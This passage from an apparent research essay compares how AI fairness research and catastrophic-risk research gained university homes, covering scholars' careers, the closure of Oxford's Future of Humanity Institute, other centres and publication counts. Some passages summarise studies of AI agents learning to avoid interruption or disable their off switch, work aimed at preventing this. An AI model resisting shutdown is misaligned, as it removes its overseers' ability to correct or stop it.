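### Four careers

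Friedman is the clearest example. She developed value-sensitive design as a computer scientist at Colby, a small college, then moved to the University of Washington's Information School, where she taught the method and ran a research group on it.

Deirdre Mulligan was a lawyer at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington advocacy group, before she became the founding director of a technology-law clinic at Berkeley's law school, where students worked on real cases under supervision. In 2008 she joined the faculty of Berkeley's School of Information. One of her courses there, Technology and Delegation, covered how technical design affects privacy, fairness and free expression. Berkeley had therefore hired someone who could supervise fairness research several years before the field's first workshop.

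Barocas held a doctorate in media, culture and communication from New York University, where he had been a fellow of the Information Law Institute as a student. By 2015 he was a postdoctoral researcher at a Princeton centre run jointly by the computer science department and the public policy school. His first professorship was in information science at Cornell, in a department that grew out of the university's computing faculty rather than a library school. He taught a course there called Ethics and Policy in Data Science. A communication department might have found his work too legal and a law school might have wanted a law degree, but in information science his mix of fields was an advantage.

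Selbst had a more conventional background for a legal academic. Before law school he designed electrical circuits. Afterwards he was a privacy research fellow at the same institute as Barocas, worked for the consumer group Public Citizen and clerked for two federal judges. American law schools value clerkships highly and expect new professors to teach standard subjects. After further research fellowships he joined the law faculty at the University of California, Los Angeles. A hiring committee there could judge him by the usual criteria and treat his knowledge of machine learning as an extra.

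A federal agency was treating the subject as a serious legal problem before either Barocas or Selbst, who testified in 2015, had a faculty post. Both had passed through the same NYU institute. According to Jotwell, their article was at the intersection of two existing circles, one around Nissenbaum at NYU and the other around the computer scientist Ed Felten at Princeton. NYU's Technology Law and Policy Clinic later cooperated in holding the first FAT* conference, according to ACM FAccT.

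These four people all found posts, so their histories can't show how many others with similar training looked for one and failed. Law and information schools also didn't sustain the field alone. In the small survey by Laufer and colleagues, 44 respondents claimed expertise in science or engineering and only 23 in the humanities, social sciences or arts, with some claiming both. The research's fit with discrimination law helps explain why a law school could hire Selbst, but it does much less to explain why a computer science department would hire someone who proved theorems about fair classifiers.

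### Could other disciplines have taken in catastrophic-risk research?

Scholars had to work out how fairness research fit with discrimination law. Title VII does not mention machine learning, and Barocas and Selbst needed sixty pages to connect the two. Perhaps catastrophic-risk research lacked a similar connection only because nobody had worked one out.

Tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, was a good candidate. It is a standard first-year course in American law schools, so they regularly need people to teach it. It also has rules for unusually dangerous activities. For example, a company that uses explosives must generally pay for the damage they cause, even if it was careful. A scholar in 2015 could have asked whether training a very capable AI system should fall under the same rule. She could also have written about the judgment-proof problem, in which the threat of damages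 fails to deter a company because a disaster would cost far more than the company owns. Legal scholars had already studied this problem for nuclear power and toxic waste.

At least one practising lawyer, Matthew Scherer, wrote about the possibility that humans might lose control of an AI system. His 2016 article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, "Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems", proposed an agency that would certify AI systems as safe. Makers of certified systems would face limited liability, and makers of uncertified ones would face strict liability. The article's publication shows that a respectable law journal would print such work, but not that a faculty would have hired someone to do more of it.

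Catastrophic AI risk did raise a real problem in tort law. Under a well-known test for negligence, which Judge Learned Hand stated in 1947, a person is at fault for omitting a precaution if it would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. If an AI disaster would kill eight billion people and a court valued each life at $10 million, a one-in-a-million chance of disaster would justify spending up to $80 billion on prevention, while a one-in-a-billion chance would justify only $80 million. A scholar in 2015 had no good way to choose between those probabilities, whereas a discrimination lawyer could count how many people from each group passed a screening process. Hand's test could therefore be applied to AI disasters, but it did little to settle how much precaution the law required.

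National-security law offered a narrower opening. Lawyers in that field were already debating autonomous weapons, which the US Defense Department had addressed in a 2012 directive and the United Nations had discussed in meetings from 2014. A candidate could have taught the law of armed conflict and published on whether a commander can be responsible for what an autonomous weapon attacks. That research would have dealt with human control of machines, but the machines would have been ones that governments build to kill. The central argument about catastrophic risk concerns systems that cause harm even though their makers wanted something harmless, and much of the law of war would not apply to them.

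Safety engineering was closer in substance. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had argued for years that accidents often happen even though every component works as specified, because the specification was wrong. The designers of a reward-hacking AI system have much the same problem. Someone trained in her methods could have taught system safety to engineers in 2015 and published on automated driving, which was then reaching ordinary roads. But these methods start from a particular design with known operators and hazards. An engineer could apply them to a self-driving car but not to the advanced systems that worried Bostrom and Yudkowsky, which had no design to examine.

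The obstacle therefore differed between disciplines. In safety engineering it was largely the subject, since engineers need something to analyse. In tort law it was probably more a shortage of people. A candidate could have taught torts, which every law school offers, and published on liability for extreme harms before any court had ruled on AI, just as Barocas and Selbst wrote about data mining without waiting for a ruling. But the best-known early writers on catastrophic risk were philosophers, computer scientists and the self-taught Yudkowsky. Few people with law degrees and clerkships had joined them, so a law school that wanted to hire such a candidate in 2015 would have found hardly any.

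Gabriel Weil's later career gives this explanation some support. In 2024, as an assistant professor at Touro University's law school, he argued in a paper on tort law and catastrophic AI risk that courts should award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been uninsurable disasters. The company would then, in effect, pay in advance for harms too large to compensate afterwards. Weil used familiar legal tools, as Barocas and Selbst had done ten years earlier. But by 2024 capable AI systems were in wide use and governments were discussing extreme risks, so we can't tell from his example whether the same paper would have appealed to a hiring committee in 2015.

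## What happened when universities housed research on catastrophic risk?

Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute was the most prominent attempt to study catastrophic risk inside a university. It lasted nineteen years, had about 40 staff at its peak, and closed in 2024 after a long dispute with the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it. Lack of money did not cause the closure, since the institute was never able to spend a large part of its biggest grant. The Global Priorities Institute, which got on better with the same faculty, closed fifteen months later. Related centres at Cambridge and Berkeley survived.

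### How the Future of Humanity Institute grew

In 2005 James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist, gave Oxford over £70 million, then its largest donation. The journalist Tom Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that a small part of this gift funded Bostrom and a few researchers for three years.

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) struggled to find other money. Anders Sandberg (2024), who joined in January 2006, explains in the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, that academic funders prefer research with prestige, a track record, a clear target and an obvious discipline. FHI began with none of these, so its first major project was an EU-funded study of the ethics of enhancing human mental abilities. The staff wrote what the grant required and spent the remaining time on questions they cared about more. They also had to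 satisfy appointment panels that included outside members of the faculty, who wanted candidates whose work ordinary academics would understand. The staff produced 40 journal papers in about twenty months, though Sandberg suspects that a fair amount of this work served the grants more than the institute's purpose.

Catastrophic risk gradually became the institute's main subject. In 2008 the institute held a conference on it, where Yudkowsky spoke, and Bostrom co-edited a book of essays on dangers such as asteroids, nuclear war and AI. The next year he began a book on existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's prospects. Its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, the 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*.

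Many AI researchers doubted there was any science in the subject, so FHI's staff began to publish at AI conferences. In "Safely Interruptible Agents" (2016), Laurent Orseau of the AI company DeepMind and FHI's Stuart Armstrong studied a problem with systems that learn from rewards. If a person often stops a robot before it can collect its reward, the robot may learn to avoid being stopped. Orseau and Armstrong proved that one standard learning method does not have this problem and that another can be fixed with a small change. Computer scientists could check the proof without sharing Bostrom's view of the future.

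The success of *Superintelligence* made it easier to raise money. Until 2016 about 60% of FHI's funding had come from Martin's school at Oxford, 20% from private donors and 20% from Amlin, a reinsurance company. Amlin paid for research on whether insurers were creating a shared weakness by all relying on the same catastrophe models. Sandberg found this work useful but not a natural fit. The institute's largest funder then became Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, the movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. The foundation gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The 2018 grant was the largest in the philosophy faculty's history and about three times what the school, Amlin and the private donors had together provided in eleven years.

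FHI used the new money to expand well beyond philosophy. It had already set up an AI governance programme under the political scientist Allan Dafoe in 2017. In 2018 it began giving young researchers two years to explore the field, and it paid for doctoral students in subjects including law, engineering and zoology. Sandberg recalls that desks filled every conceivable space and that research meetings were standing room only.

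However, the institute offered almost nobody a lasting job. Its contracts ran for two or three years, and only about 30% of the people it hired got an extension. Sandberg defends the short contracts as the only way to take a chance on unusual candidates, because the university made it practically impossible to dismiss anyone. Bostrom also excused his staff from teaching to let them concentrate on research. This freedom attracted good people, but it left FHI with no courses that could justify a permanent post. FHI had some of what makes a university home, namely students and places to publish, but it depended on grants for nearly everything else.

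### The freeze and the closure

In 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from hiring staff or raising money. It made occasional exceptions after negotiation, but the institute couldn't grow. Much of the £13.3 million was for new staff, so a large part went unspent. Sandberg says the faculty lacked the administrative capacity to process all the hiring even before the freeze.

Dafoe's group, by then the largest in the institute, left the university in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Another researcher, Jan Kulveit, had led a project that forecast the spread of COVID-19 and wanted to extend it to the whole world before a second wave. A donor offered to pay, but Kulveit needed to hire outside software engineers, and accepting the grant proved too difficult for the university. He never carried out the expansion. By June 2022 the institute was back to its 2017 staff numbers.

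Senior staff considered hiring a chief executive to manage the institute while Bostrom directed research, joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the physics department, and leaving the university. Many of them were reluctant to give up the Oxford name. None of the plans succeeded, and in late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. In March 2024 Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher, learned of the closure from an IT worker who told him he would have to return his computer. The institute closed on 16 April.

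The freeze began before two well-known embarrassments, so they can't explain how it started. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was planning large donations to catastrophic-risk research, collapsed in late 2022. A racist email that Bostrom had written in 1996 became public in January 2023, when the freeze was more than two years old. Someone Oxford had consulted about FHI's future before the email came out wrote in *FHI has shut down yesterday*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, that relations with the faculty were already highly dysfunctional.

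### Who was to blame?

Leaders of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) mostly blamed the faculty for the institute's closure. The closing statement on FHI's website refers to "increasing administrative headwinds" there, and Bostrom, quoted in the Oxford Times, called the outcome "death by bureaucracy". Sandberg describes slow decisions and rigid rules gradually suffocating the institute. His colleagues invented a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the amount needed to get a small grant into the institute's account after the funder and the university had both approved it.

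Oxford has given few public reasons for closing FHI. In its statement, the university explained only that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and decided on the closure after doing so. It also acknowledged FHI's contribution and said it expects researchers elsewhere in the university to continue the work. When Ough sent detailed questions, the university replied with the same statement. Several former staff told him that relations worsened after Chris Timpson became chair of the faculty in 2018, but Timpson declined to comment. Bostrom said the university told him it lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute.

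Some former FHI staff thought it had brought much of the trouble on itself. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran its administration in the early 2010s, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". When he arrived in 2011, his new colleagues regarded the faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant who blocked everything they wanted. Ó hÉigeartaigh began meeting the administrator monthly and found that FHI could do nearly all of it if it followed the procedures and told the right people in advance. The administrator later worked on a public holiday to help with a visa emergency. Ó hÉigeartaigh also thinks Oxford behaved very badly at times, but no worse than one would expect of such a large, old institution.

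The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, who led the programme for young researchers, made a related criticism when he resigned in August 2021. In a letter to Bostrom, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt. Bostrom thought the letter was well meant but said it set the institute back by about a year.

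Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty valued peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals that attracted many citations, whereas FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". A policy proposal that a minister read could count as a success for FHI but do nothing for the faculty's standing in philosophy. One participant in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion sympathised with Oxford, arguing that FHI had blurred the line between research and activism with papers such as a proposal for a national biosecurity institute. Another replied that social scientists recommend policies all the time. Both may be right, since a paper that is normal in a school of government can look out of place in a philosophy faculty.

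This evidence comes almost entirely from FHI's side. Even Ough's article appeared in Asterisk, a magazine that has received money from Open Philanthropy. But former staff who criticised their own institute had little reason to invent its faults. Sandberg concedes that FHI did not put enough effort into university politics, made serious mistakes in communicating with other parts of Oxford, and kept an informal structure after it had grown too large for one.

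Ó hÉigeartaigh's experience suggests that better manners would have helped, at least while the institute was small. By 2019 FHI's size was also a problem. It had grown larger than the faculty that housed it, and most of its researchers were not philosophers. The faculty's administrators had to handle the contracts, visas and travel of people whose work few of its professors could assess. Charitable grants often contribute little to a university's overheads, so the £13.3 million may have brought the faculty more work without enough money to pay for it.

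Bostrom identified a deeper mismatch. He told Ough that a philosophy faculty hires someone to teach ancient philosophy and forty years later hires another specialist in the same subject, while FHI wanted to change its subjects as the world changed. Sandberg describes FHI's normal method as starting work on a neglected topic, attracting others to it and moving on once they could manage alone. This was a sensible way to found new fields, and the Centre for the Governance of AI is one result. But the faculty had no particular post to renew, because FHI did not intend to study the same subjects for long.

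### A better neighbour in the same faculty

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) is the closest thing to a controlled comparison with FHI. It opened in 2018 in the same faculty, later worked in the same building and shared some of FHI's funders. Its researchers asked how people can do the most good, which led many of them to study human extinction and the risks of AI. But they approached these questions as academic philosophers and economists. Hilary Greaves, the founding director, was already an established Oxford philosopher, known for her work in the philosophy of physics and in ethics.

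The Global Priorities Institute's *History of GPI* lists staff publications in *Ethics*, *Noûs* and *The Journal of Philosophy*, three of philosophy's leading journals. Some of the staff argued against ideas popular among their funders. David Thorstad, for example, claimed in a 2024 article in *Ethics* that common calculations greatly exaggerate the value of reducing existential risk. GPI also held 20 academic workshops and trained young economists, who went on to universities such as Stanford, Chicago and MIT.

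At least one of its researchers, Elliott Thornley, worked on much the same problem as Orseau and Armstrong. In "The Shutdown Problem" (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024), he asked how to design a system that pursues its goals competently but neither resists nor seeks being switched off. He proved that agents with some apparently harmless patterns of preference will often interfere with their shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so. Decision theorists regularly prove this kind of result about how an agent with given preferences must act. Concern about losing control of advanced AI therefore did not prevent work from being published in a respected philosophy journal.

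GPI seems to have had much better relations with the faculty. A former FHI employee reported that GPI kept recruiting long after FHI no longer could. The freeze was therefore probably due to a problem the faculty had with FHI in particular, rather than a general shortage of posts or an objection to the subject.

Even so, GPI closed at the end of July 2025. Ough's article, published before the closure, had cited the institute's survival as evidence that a more conventional institute could live with the faculty's bureaucracy. The institute's history gives no reason for the closure. A departing director had earlier written that money was harder to get than before, though she denied that this explained the cuts to one of its programmes. The public record doesn't show whether the faculty, the donors or the institute's own leaders made the decision.

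In its seven years, GPI avoided most of the faults that former staff found in FHI. Good relations and a strong publication record may have let it keep hiring, but they didn't give it a lasting place in the university. Most of its researchers still depended on outside funding, and the faculty still didn't have to teach any of its main subjects.

The Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics did better on both counts. Founded in 2003, it shared offices with FHI for years but also belonged to the philosophy faculty, where students already study practical ethics. A Japanese foundation endowed a professorship for it, and an endowment can pay for a post indefinitely, whereas even a generous grant has to be won again every few years. The centre survives as the Uehiro Oxford Institute, whose *Annual Report 2026* (2026) includes the Parfit Memorial Lecture, a series that GPI used to host.

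### Cambridge and Berkeley

Senior academics gave Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) more protection. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, started it in 2012. Ó hÉigeartaigh came from FHI to be its first executive director. He had less freedom than Bostrom because he was far from being a professor and had to work with a board of senior academics, most of them from other fields. Tallinn and charitable foundations provided much of the money, and most of the researchers had fixed-term jobs.

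Price was also the first academic director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), which opened at Cambridge in 2016 with £10 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity. The centre studied present and future AI together from the beginning. One of its programmes deals with the long-term effects and risks of AI, while others cover trust, justice and the stories people tell about intelligent machines. The master's degrees it helped create were in the ethics of AI, so catastrophic-risk researchers at CFI had colleagues in a subject that could attract students and fees.

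In 2023 Cambridge put both centres in a new Institute for Technology and Humanity, whose main business was research across disciplines. In an online argument after FHI closed, one of its admirers claimed that the Cambridge centres had succeeded at looking respectable but had produced much less valuable research than FHI. Ó hÉigeartaigh disagreed, although he admitted that the centres differed from what he would have built on his own. The admirer offered no comparison of research output that an outsider could check.

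Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) had the most secure leadership. Russell was already a tenured professor and had co-written the standard AI textbook when he founded it. Open Philanthropy gave the centre about $5.6 million in 2016 and $11.4 million in 2021. These grants paid for students, postdoctoral researchers and staff, but Russell and the other professors didn't depend on them for their jobs. The students received ordinary Berkeley doctorates.

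CHAI's best-known early work also fitted easily into computer science. In "The Off-Switch Game" (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three Berkeley professors, including Russell, modelled a robot that is unsure whether a person would want it to take an action. The robot can act, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. Suppose it believes there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off has a value of 0. If the robot waits, the person will allow the action only when it is good, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6.

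More generally, if U is the unknown value of the action, waiting is worth the expected value of max(U, 0), which is never less than the expected value of acting or switching off. The robot therefore has a reason not to disable the off switch. But a robot that was sure of U would gain nothing by waiting, and one that expected the person to make mistakes might do better by ignoring that person. These limits gave other computer scientists problems to work on. Hadfield-Menell, then a doctoral student, later became a professor at MIT.

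| Centre | Host unit | Main funding | Permanent posts | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI (2005) | Oxford Faculty of Philosophy | James Martin's gift, then Open Philanthropy | Almost none; most contracts lasted two or three years | Closed April 2024 |
| GPI (2018) | Oxford Faculty of Philosophy | Open Philanthropy and other donors | Founding director had one; most researchers did not | Closed July 2025 |
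| CSER (2012) | Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity | Jaan Tallinn and charitable foundations | Professors in other units oversaw mostly fixed-term staff | Active in 2025 |
| CFI (2016) | Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity | £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust | A few senior academics; many researchers on grants | Active in 2026 |
| CHAI (2016) | Berkeley's computer science department | About $17 million from Open Philanthropy | Russell and other professors, whom their departments pay | Active in 2025 |

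Five centres are too few to isolate a single cause. CHAI differs from FHI in discipline, country, leader and research scope, and any of these might explain its survival. The two Cambridge centres share a host and several of their early leaders, so they hardly count as separate cases. Still, both institutes in Oxford's philosophy faculty closed, while the three centres in computer science or an interdisciplinary research unit were still open a year or more after FHI closed. All five relied heavily on outside money, but the professors at Berkeley would still have had jobs if that money had stopped.

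Even CHAI may not have a permanent university home, since Berkeley could replace Russell with an AI professor who works on something else. CFI's permanence will be tested sooner, because its original ten-year grant was due to end in about 2026. It has a new executive director, Rachel Adams, which suggests that Cambridge expects it to continue.

### Do the incentives of science work against this research?

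The philosopher Adrian Currie, who had worked at CSER, offered a more general explanation in "Existential Risk, Creativity and Well-Adapted Science" (2019). He argued that modern science rewards the wrong kind of work for studying existential risk. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Existential risks are unprecedented and complex, and they cut across disciplines. Researchers can't observe a series of human extinctions and compare them, and they have no settled method for studying them.
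2. When nobody knows which approach will work, a research community should explore many very different ones. Currie calls a community creative if it searches widely in this way.
3. Scientists depend on publications and grants, and established specialists decide who gets them. It is safer for a young scientist to take a small step from accepted work than to try something that may produce nothing.
4. The incentives of science therefore discourage the wide search that existential risk requires, and anyone who wants better research on it should try to change them.

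Currie calls a science "well adapted" when its incentives suit the problem it addresses. He doesn't claim that all science should be more adventurous. Chemists who already have a reliable method may learn most by applying it carefully to one compound after another. He thinks the same caution is a mistake in a subject that doesn't yet have established methods.

FHI's first years fit this argument closely. Its staff studied human enhancement partly because they could get a grant for it, and appointment panels limited whom they could hire. When Open Philanthropy offered money with few conditions, they quickly moved into biosecurity, AI governance and the moral status of digital minds. Bostrom had built something close to what Currie recommended, a place where researchers could fail without losing their colleagues' respect, but they were on short contracts and could still lose their jobs.

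FHI's later history fits Currie's argument less well. By 2018 FHI no longer competed for grants in the ordinary way and no longer put much pressure on its staff to publish in journals. It later closed anyway, after a dispute over hiring, procedure and control. Currie's argument is about what scientists choose to study, and it explains less about whether a faculty can administer an institute larger than itself. Academic funders were also not always hostile. After *Superintelligence* appeared, the European Research Council gave FHI €2 million to study how to make decisions under radical uncertainty.

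GPI and CHAI pose a different difficulty for Currie's argument. Philosophy journals published GPI's papers on infinite populations and tiny chances of enormous value, and computer scientists accepted CHAI's work on off switches. Existing disciplines can evidently reward some very speculative research if it comes in a form they know how to judge, such as a proof. Currie could reply that this supports his argument, because the parts of the subject that lend themselves to proofs found a place in universities, though they may not have been the most important parts, while forecasting, strategy and interdisciplinary work depended on special institutes.

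There is also a case for the caution that Currie criticises. Experiments usually expose a bad idea in biology, but a bad theory about human extinction could survive for decades because events never test it. Sceptical reviewers are then one of the few protections against error. How much freedom such a field should have depends on whether missing a real danger is worse than spending years on an imaginary one, and people who disagree about the size of the danger will answer differently.

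## How far does the contrast hold when it is measured?

By 2025 researchers were publishing about as many papers on AI safety as on AI ethics at the main AI conferences, so the two fields can't differ only in how much they publish. But ethics papers were far more common in 2020, and few of the recent safety papers are directly about catastrophe. Paper counts also don't measure how many researchers have permanent posts, which matter more in giving a field a university home.

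### Counting papers

Roytburg and Miller made one of the broadest comparisons. They collected 102,329 papers from 2020 to 2025 at four general AI conferences, five language-processing venues, and three specialised conferences. The specialised conferences were FAccT, the similar AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society), and SaTML, which covers secure and trustworthy machine learning.

To find the relevant papers, they took 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms from surveys of the two fields and kept the 11,831 papers that contained at least one. In a trial on 225 papers whose subject they already knew, the search found 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but it also let in many irrelevant ones. They therefore used a language model to check each title and abstract and discard papers that were mainly about something else. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions, and each agreed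 with more than 90% of them.

This left 6,442 papers. A paper counted as safety if it contained only safety keywords, as ethics if it contained only ethics keywords, and as mixed if it contained both. There were 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones.

Safety researchers reached this total almost without a conference of their own. SaTML, the nearest thing to a safety conference among the twelve, accounted for only 112 of the 6,442 papers, while FAccT and AIES together accounted for 1,349. Most safety papers evidently appeared at general conferences such as NeurIPS, so by 2025 engineers who worked on safety had a recognised place to publish.

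### How separate are the two groups?

Roytburg and Miller also studied who writes papers with whom. Their main measure was homophily, the share of co-author pairs in which both people belong to the same field. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection, it was 83.1%.

A figure like this means little unless we know what chance would produce. Roytburg and Miller compared it with randomised networks and found the difference statistically significant, but they did not print the expected value. Their other figures allow a rough estimate. Safety researchers had 73.5% of their links within their own group, and ethics researchers had 68.2%. To fit the overall 83.1%, safety researchers must account for about 55% of all link ends and ethics researchers for about 45%. If people chose co-authors regardless of field, the share of links within a group would be about 0.55² + 0.45²,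 or roughly half.

Part of the large gap between 83% and 50% comes from how authors are labelled. The labels depend on the keywords in each author's papers, so writing a paper together moves both authors towards the same label. Someone who has written only pure safety papers cannot have a joint paper with someone who has written only pure ethics papers. Randomly reassigning the labels removes this effect from the baseline but not from the real network, which makes the real network look more divided than it is. In addition, 51% of the 4,564 authors were mixed, because their papers contained terms from both lists. They must have gone into one group or the other for the homophily calculation, since otherwise no link could have crossed between the groups.

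The other network measures show much smaller departures from chance.

| Measure | Observed | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Co-authorship links within one group | 83.1% | About 50% (rough estimate) |
| Safety–ethics pairs linked within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |
| Connecting paths that run through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| The same, after removing the 50 best-connected authors | 13.2% | 14.1% |

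A step here is one co-authorship link, so two people who have never written together but share a co-author are two steps apart. When Roytburg and Miller looked at pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher, 16.9% were within five steps of each other, a real difference from the 21.5% they found after shuffling the labels. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers were that close, so an ethics researcher picked at random was slightly more likely to be within five steps of a given safety researcher than of another ethics researcher. Safety researchers were more closely connected, with 23.6% of pairs within five steps. At seven steps, the gap between cross-group pairs and the average for pairs within a group shrank to one percentage point and was no longer statistically significant.

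The figures on connecting paths are weaker still. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two groups, but the share was 52.9% even with shuffled labels, because a few prolific authors hold most networks of this kind together. Roytburg and Miller call the connections extremely fragile, noting that the top 1% carried none of these paths once they had removed the 100 best-connected authors, but the share also fell to zero in both kinds of randomised network.

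There is fairly good evidence that researchers in each field mostly write with others in that field, but little evidence that the two fields are unusually far apart. Neither point explains why only one of them found university homes, since chemists and historians also rarely write together and both have departments.

### What counts as a safety paper?

The nearly equal numbers of safety and ethics papers depend heavily on the keywords. The safety list included "AI control" and "existential risk", but also "interpretability", "explainability", "out-of-distribution", "testing" and "validation". A paper on explaining a medical classifier's decisions to doctors could therefore count as safety, even if it had nothing to do with losing control of an AI system. The ethics list was also broad, with terms such as "copyright" and "misinformation", but these mostly describe subjects that ethics researchers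 study.

Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers published between 2020 and 2025 in the main programmes of ten conferences, nine of which Roytburg and Miller had also covered. Silva defined safety more strictly, as aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable AI systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe, and put general work on reliability and explanation in a separate category. Among papers in both collections, only 27.3% of those that Roytburg and Miller had called safety met this definition, whereas the two studies agreed on 81.1% of the ethics papers.

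Under the narrower definition there were 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers over the six years, and nearly all the safety papers were recent:

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 34 (0.5% of all papers) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| Ethics papers | 318 | 1,213 (6.0%) |

Most of the change came after 2023, when there were still only 160 safety papers. The number rose to 580 in 2024 and more than doubled the next year. Ethics research also grew, but only about as fast as the conferences.

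In 2020, ethics papers outnumbered safety papers by more than nine to one, so a department that wanted to hire in one of these areas had many more published candidates in ethics. This gap existed while fairness research was getting established in universities, but it had disappeared at these conferences by 2025. Permanent posts tend to follow papers with a long delay. A student who started a doctorate on AI safety during the 2024 surge may not apply for professorships until about 2029, so it is too early to judge how the surge will affect hiring.

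Safety and ethics papers also differed in where they were published. Silva found 97.1% of safety papers at the general AI and language conferences and only 63 at the three ethics conferences in the sample. Ethics papers were more spread out, but about two-thirds of them appeared at the general conferences, even with FAccT available.

Few of the safety papers were about the most direct dangers. Only 28, or 1.3%, were mainly about scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, biological risks, or controlling systems that might resist control. Another six dealt with strategy and forecasting. Interpretability, alignment training and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) made up 72% of the safety papers.

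The count of 28 is too low for catastrophic-risk research, because each paper had only one main topic and much of the work on interpretability or on supervising very capable systems is meant to help prevent a loss of control. But the full 2,182 is probably too high, because companies also want to understand their models and stop them from producing embarrassing answers. The purpose is often unclear from a paper's title and abstract.

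Silva also has an interest in the result. The paper argues that the accepted meaning of AI safety excludes harm to Black people, and a low count of papers on catastrophe supports its picture of a field that neglects even its own stated concerns. The method limits how far this interest could affect the numbers. A second language model repeated the classification on samples, and the two models agreed on 98% of decisions about whether a paper belonged to either field. They agreed less well on whether the field was a paper's real concern or only mentioned in passing, so the exact totals are less certain than the trend.

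An earlier review of journals and conferences also found little work on catastrophe. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two large academic databases for AI papers that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers by following references from 11 influential works, then read the candidates and kept 383. The largest of the eight groups dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs, such as how to train an image classifier when some training images are mislabelled. The smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, contained the few papers on existential risk. In a later article, *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) wrote that only "a very small fraction" of the 383 explicitly concerned extinction.

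The search terms partly determined this result. "Robust" is a common word in engineering, and many people who use it have no connection to the AI safety community. The search also closed on 1 November 2023, just before the number of safety papers began to rise sharply. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety is much broader than existential risk and continues older work in safety engineering. For the comparison with fairness research, their review suggests that the kinds of safety research with the strongest academic record before 2024 were mostly not catastrophic-risk research.

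### What the conferences leave out

All the conference counts so far miss work that researchers published elsewhere. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints, which are papers put online before peer review. This was reasonable, because many preprints later appear at a conference and would have been counted twice. But a good deal of catastrophic-risk research appears only as preprints, company reports or posts on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites where many alignment researchers discuss their work, so the conference figures understate how much of it there is.

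They also understate fairness and ethics research, because conference counts omit journals, law reviews and books. Barocas and Selbst's article on disparate impact, probably the best-known legal work in the field, would not appear in any of these collections. Thornley's paper on the shutdown problem would also be missing, because it came out in a philosophy journal. Omitting journals probably undercounts ethics research more, since that field has many more lawyers and social scientists, while omitting preprints and forums undercounts catastrophic-risk research more. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

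The contrast also shows in how hard the papers were to collect. For a second study, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) wanted about equal numbers from each field. For ethics, they took 1,770 papers from the proceedings of AIES and FAccT. No peer-reviewed conference was devoted exclusively to AI safety, so they began with the 383 papers they had already collected and gathered another 1,397 from the websites of 35 research organisations and from individual researchers. An outsider or a hiring committee trying to learn what counts as good work in catastrophic-risk research faces the same problem.

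The organisations they searched include companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, the British government's AI Security Institute, and non-profits such as Redwood Research and Palisade Research. About a third are university groups, among them CHAI at Berkeley, CSER at Cambridge, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and a group at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The list also includes the Future of Humanity Institute, which had already closed, and the Global Priorities Institute, which closed about three weeks after the search ended in July 2025. Because the list covers prominent organisations rather than all of them, the proportion is only a rough guide to where this research takes place.

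The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI's new conference may make such searches easier, because it covers both fields and has its own proceedings. Roytburg and Miller published their study there in 2026, but they point out that even this conference's call for papers tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

### Universities and companies

Companies do not publish most AI safety papers, at least on a broad definition of safety, though one might expect them to if catastrophic-risk research had left the universities. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, from January 2020 to March 2025. They compared six American universities (Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford and Washington) with five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind,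 Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). Of the papers on safety and reliability, 795 had an author at one of the universities and 383 had an author at one of the companies.

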